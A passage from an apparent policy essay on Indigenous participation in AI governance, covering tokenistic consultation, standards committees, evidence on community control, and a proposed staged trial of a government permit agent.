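The same problem arises within the United States. The Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*, an account of a November 2026 panel for investors, notes that 575 tribes can mean 575 approaches to AI. Companies already handle this kind of variation when they calculate sales tax for thousands of American counties and cities, which they can do because those places publish their rates. Tribes could similarly publish their data rules in a common format, and the consortium could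 help those that have no lawyers.

### Token participation

Consultation can be tokenistic, as when a ministry invites one Indigenous person to a meeting and reports that it has listened. Arista warned the UN panel about a subtler form of tokenism, in which computer scientists and linguists lead many projects on Indigenous languages and few fluent speakers or knowledge experts help shape them. She wants organisers to check people's credentials and authority, so that they don't treat someone's identity as proof that the person knows the tradition.

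It also matters when people take part. Olivier Alais of the telecommunications agency ITU told the panel that Indigenous peoples could make much more use of the committees that write technical standards. These committees decide how systems will behave before any ministry buys them. If a standard for land registers had no field for common ownership, software in dozens of countries could repeat the river valley's problem. But this work takes years of long, technical meetings, so if participants weren't paid, they would mostly be people whose employers have an interest in the result.

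The best way to tell whether participation is token is to check whether it ever changes a decision. If an advisory board has reviewed 40 systems and the ministry has launched all 40 unaltered, either the systems needed no changes or the board has no influence. The public could judge which is true if the ministry published what the board asked for, what changed, and why the ministry refused the rest.

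### Evidence on outcomes

Hardly any evidence shows whether giving communities more power leads to better AI systems. The audit of New Zealand's tracing app measured how well the app met Māori criteria, but not whether meeting them more fully would have protected more people. In the United States, 84 percent of the 200 people at a 2025 conference on AI in Indian Country said they already used AI, but people who attend such a conference are more likely to use it than most. Gray and colleagues' account of the Cherokee policy drew on what the tribe's leaders said at the same conference, and no outsider seems to have evaluated the policy.

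Older research on other resources is more encouraging. In 1994, the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found that tribes that took over managing their forests from federal officials tended to produce more timber and get better prices for it. The managers then worked for the forests' owners, and a people that runs its own permit agent would have a similar reason to get things right. But mistakes in a land register are harder to spot than a drop in timber output, and may go unnoticed until digging starts.

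A government could learn more by introducing an agent in stages. The environment ministry might use it in twelve valleys, with joint boards in six chosen at random and ordinary consultation in the other six. After two years, researchers could compare how long applicants waited, how many permits the ministry had to withdraw, and how often residents complained. The river people and their neighbours should help choose the measures, because the ministry might otherwise count only the permits.
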